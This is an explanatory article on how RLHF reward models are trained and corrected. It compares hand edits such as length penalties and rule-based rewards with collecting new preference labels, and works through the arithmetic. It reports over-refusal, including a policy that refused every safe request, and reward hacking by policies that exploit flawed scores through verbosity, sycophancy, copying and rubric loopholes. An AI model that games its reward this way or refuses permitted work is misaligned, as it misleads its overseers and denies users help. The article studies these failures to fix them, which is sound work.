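# Editing a learned reward model by hand or collecting new feedback to correct it

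## How reward models are learned, how they fail and how they can be changed

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system, usually an answer to a prompt. It stands in for human judgement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which the system generates answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kinds that score well. This training produces far more answers than people could grade. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to at most 60,000 human comparisons, then used it to score answers over two million training episodes.

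A reward model may mistakenly give high scores for length, flattery or a confident tone, and a system trained against it will learn to produce them. The designers can edit the reward by hand, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each extra word, or they can collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. Which works better depends largely on how the fault got into the reward model.

### From comparisons to a score

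Reward models learn from preference data, which are records of which of two outputs a judge preferred. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to score answers consistently on an absolute scale, so they asked people to pick the best of four answers instead. Pairs are now the usual format. The judge may be a paid worker, a chatbot user or another language model. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) attribute the interest in AI judges to the cost of human ones and to how often language models agree with people. Human judges sometimes disagree. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

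The usual way to get from noisy choices to a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

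Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that reads the model's final internal state and outputs one number. They then adjust the whole thing to minimise this loss, averaged over the preference data:

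loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the rejected answer scores higher. Minimising the loss is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

That loss does not include the reason for a choice. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a model that scores length can fit the data about as well as one that scores quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat it as a basic limit of the method that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that more data of the same kind does not settle which is right.

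### Training a policy against the score

The policy is the system in training, the one whose answers the reward model scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from it and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left at that, the policy would drift wherever the scores led, so developers add a penalty for drifting. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is the average of:

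r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, and π_ref is a frozen reference policy, usually the policy's starting point. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference's. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

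The main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only near the answers it learned from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the human judges rated only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

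This optimisation problem has an exact solution, which shows how much the penalty can do:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Each answer starts from its old probability, which rises or falls according to its score. A wrong answer with an inflated score still gains probability at the expense of a right answer with a lower score, and a larger β only makes the gain smaller. The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so, as Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. Checking only the rankings after editing a reward model will miss this difference.

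### Reward hacking

The proxy reward is the reward that training optimises. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on what the designers want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" as the true value of an answer minus its proxy score. They describe verbosity, flattery and faked reasoning as different ways of exploiting this gap.

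Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. So an incomplete reward can be safe, but it is hard to see in advance which omissions are harmless. However, once every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, reversals are possible unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as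 the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

By that standard, practically every learned reward is hackable, before and after any correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more forgiving definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This definition is more useful for judging a repair because it depends on whether training leaves us worse off than not training.

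In practice, the damage from optimizing a proxy reward often appears late. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. Here the policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score doesn't quite measure the right thing.

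The errors that a policy exploits have at least two origins, and they call for different repairs. Some errors come from the human judgements used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% in their summaries of news articles, straight from the source. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some labellers used it as a quick sign of accuracy. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would still have taught the models to copy. Other errors arise because optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. On those outputs, according to Wang and colleagues, superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Lambert gives the example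 of a policy that repeats rare tokens (word fragments) because they happen to raise the score.

Rewards can still be flawed when an AI or a program replaces the human judge. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward learned from an AI judge has the same blind spots as that judge, and that a program that checks only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

### Direct edits and new feedback

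A direct edit is a change that the designers make to the reward without new preference labels deciding its content. If they write it to block one failure they have observed, it is a patch. Direct edits come in several forms:

- Added rules and penalties. The designers add a correction term, a function that changes the existing scores. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, subtract a fixed amount for every hundred tokens of an answer. *IR³* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, which first splits an estimated reward into a clean part and a hacked part and then subtracts the hacked part.
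- Constraints. Instead of charging a fixed price for the bad feature, the designers set a ceiling on it. In the constrained method of *IR³* the penalty grows for as long as the average hacked reward is above the ceiling, and relaxes once it is below.
- Overridden scores. Ziegler and colleagues wanted story continuations to reach the end of a sentence between the 16th and 24th token. Any continuation without a full stop there got a fixed reward of −1, whatever the reward model made of it.
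- Changes to a grader's written criteria. A grader is a language model or program that checks an output against written criteria, and its designers can simply rewrite them. Rule-based rewards, which compute a score from such criteria, are open to the same kind of edit.
- Changes inside the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, find a probe, a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks a feature such as length, and remove the part of each activation that lies along it before the model computes its score.

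New feedback means judgements that the designers collect, correct or construct and then use to retrain the reward model. The simplest form is relabelling, in which judges assess old comparisons again with better instructions. Relabelling would suit the copying summarisers, because their fault came from what the labellers looked for.

On-policy feedback is judgements of outputs from the policy being trained, so it covers the kinds of output that the policy has started to produce and the old data lacks. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on fresh feedback of this kind 19 times during a run. This helped with summarising but made little difference to writing style. It also made the software harder to build and the labels harder to check, and they concluded that collecting feedback in separate batches would be better. Lambert notes in the same book's chapter on preference data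 that people now use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models as well as from the latest version.

A third kind of new feedback is the counterfactual pair, two outputs made to differ in only one feature. To study length, Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to school maths problems so that they were wordier but still correct.

Several methods belong to both groups. Lambert describes one for teaching a model to follow precise instructions, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. The developers prompt a model once with the instruction and once without it, then record the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected. A written rule decides the label, as in a direct edit, but the reward model learns the rule through retraining, as it does with new feedback. A rule applied directly to the score holds for every output exactly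 as written, including any mistakes in it. A reward model that learns the rule from examples may extend it well or badly to cases the rule's author never considered. Fein and colleagues' probes also combine the two approaches, because they use constructed pairs to find the direction but don't require retraining the reward model.

Some common defences fall outside both groups because they limit what a policy can gain from a faulty score without correcting the fault. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists the KL penalty and ensembles (several reward models used together) among these defences.

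Any correction can have side effects, which are changes in scores or behaviour outside the failure it was meant to fix. The best-known way that safety training overshoots is over-refusal, where the system declines a request it should have answered. Lambert recalls that some chat models in 2023 declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task. He attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings, and says blaming the training method is inaccurate.

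### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has learned to give 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points for every word. A correct answer of 100 words scores 3, and a wrong answer of 400 words scores 4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a judge would choose the wrong answer is σ(1), or 0.73.

Suppose the reference policy gives the short right answer 90% of the time and the long wrong one 10% of the time. If a policy is then trained on this reward model with β at 1, the exact solution above raises the share of wrong answers to 23%. With β at 0.25, which weakens the penalty on drifting from the reference policy, the share rises to 86%.

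The designers decide to subtract a fixed amount per word. The table has the scores before the edit and after two versions of it.

| Answer | Original reward | Minus 0.01 per word | Minus 0.02 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 words | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Right, 400 words | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 100 words | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, 400 words | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Subtracting 0.01 per word repairs the reward, so every right answer scores 2 and every wrong one scores 0. Subtracting 0.02 per word makes the reward favor short answers. A wrong answer of 100 words then scores −1 and beats a right answer of 400 words, which scores −2.

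The excessive edit looks better than the exact one on the pair that prompted the repair. It gives the right answer a lead of 5 points and a probability of 0.99, compared with 2 points and 0.88 for the exact edit. The mistake shows up only on the opposite kind of pair, where the right answer is long and the wrong one is short. In the toy model, the designers can read off the right coefficient. In a real reward model they have to estimate it, and they sometimes overshoot. Fein and colleagues found length bias in all five of the reward models they tested, and several of the newer ones penalised long answers.

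Suppose instead that the designers collect one new label, in which a judge prefers the right 100-word answer to the wrong 400-word one. Training changes each weight in proportion to how wrong the prediction was and how much the two answers differ on that feature. The model gave the judge's choice a probability of 0.27, so the error is 0.73. With length counted in hundreds of words, the starting weights are 2 for correctness and 1 for length. The chosen answer scores 1 higher on correctness and 3 lower on length. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on correctness rises from 2 to 2.07 and the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.78.

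The step changed both weights, although only the one on length was wrong, because the label records which answer was better but not why. After a second identical step the weights are 2.13 and 0.61, and the model ranks this pair correctly. But it still scores a wrong answer of 500 words above a right one of 100 words (3.05 against 2.74), so much of the fault remains. Enough further steps on the same label would push the length weight below zero, the same overcorrection that the clumsy penalty caused, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens.

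Varied labels prevent the reward model from learning to score answers by length. If a judge prefers a correct 100-word answer to a wrong 400-word one in one comparison, and a correct 400-word answer to a wrong 100-word one in another, the two labels push the length weight in opposite directions. With equal numbers of each kind of comparison, the loss is lowest when the length weight is zero.

A counterfactual pair can correct the faulty length weight without changing the weight on correctness. For example, the pair might be two correct answers that make the same points, one in 100 words and the other in 400. Because they are equally correct, the weight on correctness stays at 2 whichever answer the judge picks. If the judge picks the shorter one, a single step reduces the length weight from 1 to 0.71. The wording of the question to the judges also matters. Repeated training will push the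 length weight below zero if they always favour the shorter answer, but the weight will settle at zero if they regard the two as equally good and split evenly.

Real reward models have no separate setting for length, and they may learn less from a counterfactual pair than the arithmetic suggests. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of a Bradley-Terry update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. When those representations are nearly identical, the update is weak even if the model has ranked the pair wrongly. Among pairs with about the same prediction error, updates grew steadily with distance. The weakest came from reasoning problems, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by one small slip. The paper's proposed fix, scaling each pair's update by the inverse of that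 distance, improved accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard reward-model test by more than 5%. The distance between a padded answer and its concise version is probably larger than that between a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign, so the weakness should matter less for length than for subtler faults.

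## The case for editing the reward directly

Every label in that example was an indirect way of training the reward model to ignore length, which its designers already knew shouldn't count. Designers who collect feedback must first write instructions. Annotators then interpret them, the comparisons have to cover the situations that matter, and the reward model has to learn the original instruction from thousands of choices. Each step can distort what the designers meant, and the distortion may stay hidden until the policy has finished training. A direct edit avoids these steps. It takes effect on the next answer the reward model scores, and anyone can read it to see what the policy is now rewarded for.

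The argument holds only if the designers know what they want well enough to write it down and a grader can tell whether an answer fits the description. Edits such as a ceiling on length, a fixed score for a forbidden output or a change to the reward model's internal activations don't need a language model as grader, but most of the evidence is about written rules.

The most detailed test of the argument is *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which describes how OpenAI struggled to teach safety policies through human comparisons. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting that preference through data means relabelling the comparisons or collecting more. In the rule-based version, a reply in such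 a conversation scores higher if it doesn't list outside resources.

### Sparrow and Constitutional AI

Developers were using written rules before 2024. Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind described in 2022, divided good behaviour into separate rules. Its developers collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations and trained a second reward model to detect when a reply broke a rule. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published the same year, a language model uses written principles to compare answers, and its choices become training data for the reward model.

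Mu and colleagues objected that Sparrow still relied on human data, and that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the AI judge to decide what counts as harmful. A company deploying a chatbot needs to specify which requests the system should refuse and in what tone. Mu and colleagues also objected that both methods turn the rules into a dataset, from which a reward model then has to learn them. They proposed putting the rules directly into the reward.

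### How rule-based rewards work

The designers start with two policy documents. One sorts requests into categories, and the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other assigns each category a type of response. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", which is a brief apology and a statement that the system can't help. A user who says they want to die should get a "soft refusal", which is warmer and encourages them to seek help. A request to classify a hateful sentence or summarise the history of a slur should get a proper answer.

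The designers then break these policies into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgemental language" and "provides a response to at least some part of the request". Rules define which combinations are good for each type of response. When the system should refuse, a plain apology and refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a reply with forbidden content ranks last. Refusing is unacceptable when the system should answer.

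A language model grades the replies. For each proposition, it reads the conversation and a prompt with a few examples, and the probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes a feature of the reply. Other features are the probabilities that the reply belongs to each of five overall classes, from ideal to disallowed. To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers labelled 518 replies by hand, the only human safety data the method needed. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

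The total reward for a reply y to a prompt x is then:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human comparisons of helpfulness that included no unsafe requests. The φs are the features (18 to 23 of them, depending on the type of response), and the ws are their weights.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the system should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one reply with the forbidden content. The rules put the four in order, so no annotator had to. The weights then minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs in which one reply ranks above the other:

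loss = max(0, 1 + R(x, worse) − R(x, better))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives working malware a score of 3 and a polite refusal a score of 1. The hinge loss on that pair is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, and it reaches zero once the rules raise the refusal's score by 3 points relative to the malware's. The pair then has no further influence on the weights, whereas under the Bradley-Terry loss it would. A hinge loss therefore tends to produce a correction about as large as the ranking requires, so the reward model's other judgements still affect the total.

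With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. If the designers change their minds about tone, they can edit the rule and refit the weights the same day.

### Results

The main comparison involved three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. One had no safety training data, one had human safety data and one had the rules. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which policy had produced them.

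| Policy | Safe outputs | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained on human data never produced forbidden content, but it declined about one in seven requests that it should have answered. The rules removed more than half of the unsafe outputs and raised over-refusal by about one percentage point. Mu and colleagues combined safety and avoidance of over-refusal in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which was 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for no safety data and 91.7 for human data. By that measure, the human safety data did more harm than good. But the score counts a rise in unsafe outputs as no worse than an equal rise in needless refusals, and a developer worried about malware or weapons might reasonably prefer the policy trained on human data.

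The paper's automated internal evaluation used the same propositions as the training reward, so anything the grader missed would have made the rules look more effective than they were. Outside tools, however, ranked the policies in the same order. The researchers gave the policies unsafe requests from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and had the classifier Llama Guard 2 check the replies. It judged 98.8% of replies safe for the policy trained on human data, 95.2% for the one trained with rules and 85.7% for the one with no safety data. By this measure, the rules cut unsafe replies by about two-thirds compared with no safety data, but still left about four times as many as training on human data did.

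The advantage on over-refusal was smaller on XSTest, a public set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The policy trained with rules answered 99.5% of them and the one trained on human data answered 95.5%, according to the test's own classifier. The human raters also saw these prompts, along with real chat messages flagged by a moderation filter, so most of the needless refusals they counted probably came from the flagged messages.

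### Repairing a reward model that already over-refused

The researchers also added the rules to reward models that were already faulty, which is a closer test of editing as a repair. They used smaller policies and the automated evaluation. One reward model had learned from the human safety data, and another from older safety data that no longer matched the company's policy. In this table, "required style" is the share of replies to refusable requests that had exactly the form the rules require.

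| Source of the safety reward | Safe outputs | Safe requests answered | Required style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human data plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated data | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Outdated data plus rules | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules with small hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
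| Rules with large hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the headings of the first two measures in every row except the two for outdated data. With the headings corrected, the figures agree with the paper's text.)

Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human data raised the share of safe requests answered by 16 percentage points but lowered safety by 3 points, so the edit traded one goal against the other. With the outdated data, adding the rules improved both measures. It also raised the share of refusals in the new style from zero to 75.2%, even though the examples that the policy had imitated before reinforcement learning were out of date as well. A direct edit should work best in cases like this, where a company has changed its mind about what it wants and can describe exactly how its old labels are wrong.

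The last two rows show what happened when the researchers set the weights by hand instead of fitting them. An ideal reply got 1 point, an acceptable one with flaws in style got 1/3, unacceptable and illogical replies each got −1/3, and a reply with forbidden content got −1. In a second run, they multiplied all the weights by ten. The model trained with the larger weights came within a point of the one trained on human data on safety, and it answered 12 points more of the safe requests. The smaller weights ranked the classes in the same order but barely affected the style of refusals. The fitted weights led to the fewest needless refusals of the three, although both hand-set versions were safer. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing five numbers by hand if their scale is right, and the easiest way to find the scale is to fit it.

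### How 1% of the data made a model refuse everything

The human data in these comparisons had already been corrected once. The first policy the researchers trained on it refused every safe request in their test set, and so got a perfect safety score.

The cause was a gap in the labelling instructions. Annotators had collected four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions called for varied replies but did not specify how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad reply, and only about a third did. Across the safety data, refusals therefore appeared as good replies three times as often as bad ones. The reward model learned that refusing is good and scored the refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, and nobody noticed the problem until reinforcement learning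 had finished.

To correct the reward model, the researchers took every safe prompt, replaced one of the weaker replies with a refusal from a list of about 50, and retrained the model. This counts as new feedback, but it is close to a direct edit because no annotator judged the new pairs. The researchers already knew that refusing a safe request was wrong and built the data to reflect that.

Mu and colleagues take the episode as evidence that information is lost when instructions are turned into data. With rules in the reward, a needless refusal loses points as soon as the policy produces one, however rare refusals were in the dataset. That seems right, but the original mistake was an omission by the people who wrote the instructions, and people who write rules can forget things too. The stronger argument is that mistakes in rules are easier to fix. A better grading prompt changes the score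 of every later reply at once, whereas better labelling instructions may mean throwing data away and collecting it again. OpenAI's annotators had worked on similar safety prompts for months, and the team still had to audit samples of their labels every week and explain with examples what "diverse" meant.

The episode also weakens the main comparison a little. The repaired dataset stopped the policy from refusing everything, but the policy still refused some safe requests, and nobody improved the data further. The 12-point gap on safe requests is therefore between the rules and one imperfect dataset, and better human data might have narrowed it. When the researchers cut the human data to 518 replies, the same number labelled for the rules, the resulting policy refused in the required style only 1.2% of the time. They warn that this comparison is rough because different people labelled the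 two sets.

The rules were added to a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. When the researchers removed that model's score on safety prompts and used only the rules, over-refusal rose slightly.

### Rubrics and reward models that follow principles

The approach has since spread well beyond safety, usually under the name of rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt. A grader checks each criterion separately and combines the results into a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported that training on rubrics in medicine and science clearly beat training on a judge's overall numerical rating. A related kind of reward model takes a written principle as input along with the answer, so users can change what it rewards by editing the principle.

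Changing one sentence in a rubric can have a large effect. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) altered one criterion, and its reward model's preference shifted towards the answer that the new criterion favoured, by an average of 4.58 in log-odds over 398 pairs. A shift of that size multiplies the odds roughly a hundredfold.

A reward can respond to its text and still be a bad reward, so comparisons with preference-trained models matter more than tests of whether it responds. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA made one of the cleaner comparisons in *RLBFF*. They took about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and written comments from up to three people, and had a language model turn the comments into judgments on principles, such as "code readability: no". They kept only the principles on which the annotators agreed, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter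 reward model to predict whether an answer satisfied a given principle, and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences over the same prompts and answers.

On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, the principle-following model scored 83.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 78.5%. On JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness, they scored 76.3% and 68.9%. However, the researchers had given the principle-following model the most suitable principle for each category of question, a hint the Bradley-Terry model didn't get. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the principle-following model's scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. Its lead on JudgeBench was then two points, which could easily be chance because the test has a few hundred questions.

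Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also built a test of whether a reward model can follow principles about clarity, relevance, repetition and so on. Their model scored 91.6%. The Bradley-Terry model, which never saw a principle, scored 89.5% and was slightly better on accuracy. Reward models apparently learn most of the common virtues from ordinary preference data. Written principles let designers choose among those virtues, which is most useful when they want something unusual.

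### Checklists against preference-trained reward models

Better scores on reward-model tests don't guarantee better policies. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared the policies directly. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a language model wrote a weighted checklist of yes-or-no requirements. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored two answers against each item, small programs checked exact requirements such as including a certain word, and the higher-scoring answer became the "chosen" one in a preference pair. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs. For comparison, they used other judges to label the pairs, including two leading preference-trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

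| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

Only the checklists improved the starting model on all five tests. The most informative control used the same judge without a checklist, and its scores made the policy worse on every test. Writing the criteria down evidently helped the judge.

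The title claims more than the table supports, though. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and a checklist drawn from the instruction covers the same requirements. The other two use more ordinary requests, and on AlpacaEval both preference-trained models did better than the checklists, Skywork by a wide margin. On a standard reward-model test, the checklists also scored only 71.4% at picking the safer answer, against Skywork's 93.0%, presumably because a list of what the user asked for doesn't include reasons to refuse.

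The same project contains a small example of a direct edit that needed no new labels. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it was supposed to give. The researchers added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly and without padding.

Written rules can also be useful when they are turned into training data instead of being put directly into the reward. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, although OpenAI had warned against it. For each pair of answers, they picked from a pool of 100 safety rules the five relevant ones on which the answers differed most. A language model scored the answers on those five rules, and the total scores determined the label. They then trained an ordinary reward model on the labels. In January 2025 their model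 had the highest safety score on a public leaderboard of more than 160 models. With this method, though, every change to the rules requires new labels and another round of training.

### Reading a reward and correcting what it shows

Direct edits are supposed to be readable, and a study from September 2026 illustrates this. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria. They used the 89 that varied in their experiments. Three open models each ranked sets of answers according to the constitution, and the researchers fitted a weight for each criterion to predict the rankings. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of named criteria.

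For one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the model's own rankings under it had slightly favoured sycophantic answers. The researchers could see this bias in the list of weights, whereas it would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model, and they subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. They selected the best answers under the new reward, trained on them, and asked the resulting policies to rate the same text for a user who liked it and a user who didn't. The difference between the ratings shrank substantially in all three models. The effect appeared for poems and mathematical solutions, which were in the training data, and also for arguments, which were not. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes scored the more sycophantic answer as the less sycophantic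 one.

Gaebler and colleagues also found that a written reward can resist bad labels, a benefit OpenAI's work had not tested. They altered preference data about job recommendations so that it increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. This is because the rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should benefit, so it cannot directly reward stereotypes. The rubric's weights were also fitted to unaltered rankings from other tasks, while the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned only on the altered pairs. That probably helped the rubric, but the limit on what it can directly reward comes from its criteria, not from how its weights were fitted.

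### When the grader or the text is at fault

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, calls single-number rewards "structurally inadequate" and claims that breaking a reward into criteria by itself protects against reward hacking. The best experiment on the question contradicts the second claim. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At intervals, they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and asked a panel of three frontier models whether the policy deserved that credit.

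With the weak grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine at the start of training and 65% by the end. The policy earned points for satisfying half of a two-part criterion, for claims the grader had read into the text, and for being on roughly the right topic. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not climb. A better grader therefore removes most of this problem. Both graders made almost the same kinds of error, but the strong one made them about seven times less often.

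This affects how far we can extend OpenAI's results. OpenAI used rules about easily spotted features, such as an apology, and trained its policies on each safety prompt only once. Mahmoud and colleagues used criteria about medical content and made five passes through their data. A grader that is right 94% of the time may be accurate enough for OpenAI's setup but not for the medical one.

A better grader could not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who saw only the question and the answers preferred the model from before training. The policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The designers could have read every line of the rubrics and still missed the problem, because it came from criteria that were not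 there.

The natural response is to keep revising the rubric's text, but results so far are modest. *RubricOpt* (2026) used a policy's failures to revise the rubric that guided its training and left the preference labels unchanged. The results were mixed compared with training longer on the old rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) did better by revising its criteria throughout training, which raised accuracy on a hard medical test from 8.8% to 13.0%. But restarting training with the finished rubric raised accuracy to only 9.0%, about a twentieth of the original gain. On a second test, the finished rubric recovered about a fifth of the gain. Much of the benefit seems to have come from matching the criteria to the mistakes the policy was making at the time, and a designer can't write those criteria in advance.

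Some qualities may be impossible to write down as rules. Mu and colleagues expected their method to work less well on tasks like writing a good essay, where explicit rules are hard to define. They suggested forbidding slang with a rule and using human comparisons to judge whether the essay is coherent.

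## The case for collecting new feedback

Some physical skills are easy to recognise but hard to put into rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips but had no obvious formula for rewarding a backflip. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

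Designers often know that a bad answer scored well but not why. They can't write a rule until they find the cause, whereas a judge only has to see that the answer is bad. Comparisons were clumsy in the worked example, but there the designers already knew that the reward model overvalued length. Designers can also patch only the failures they have seen, and after a patch the policy may switch to a close variant of the same failure. Judges who compare samples of the policy's current behaviour can mark down a failure that nobody anticipated.

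### What goes wrong when experts write rewards

Direct edits also require designers to predict how a policy will respond to the numbers they choose, and even experts are often bad at this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reported that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process had also used trial and error.

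Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in the field an hour to design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and set the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Giving one point for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants tried something more elaborate.

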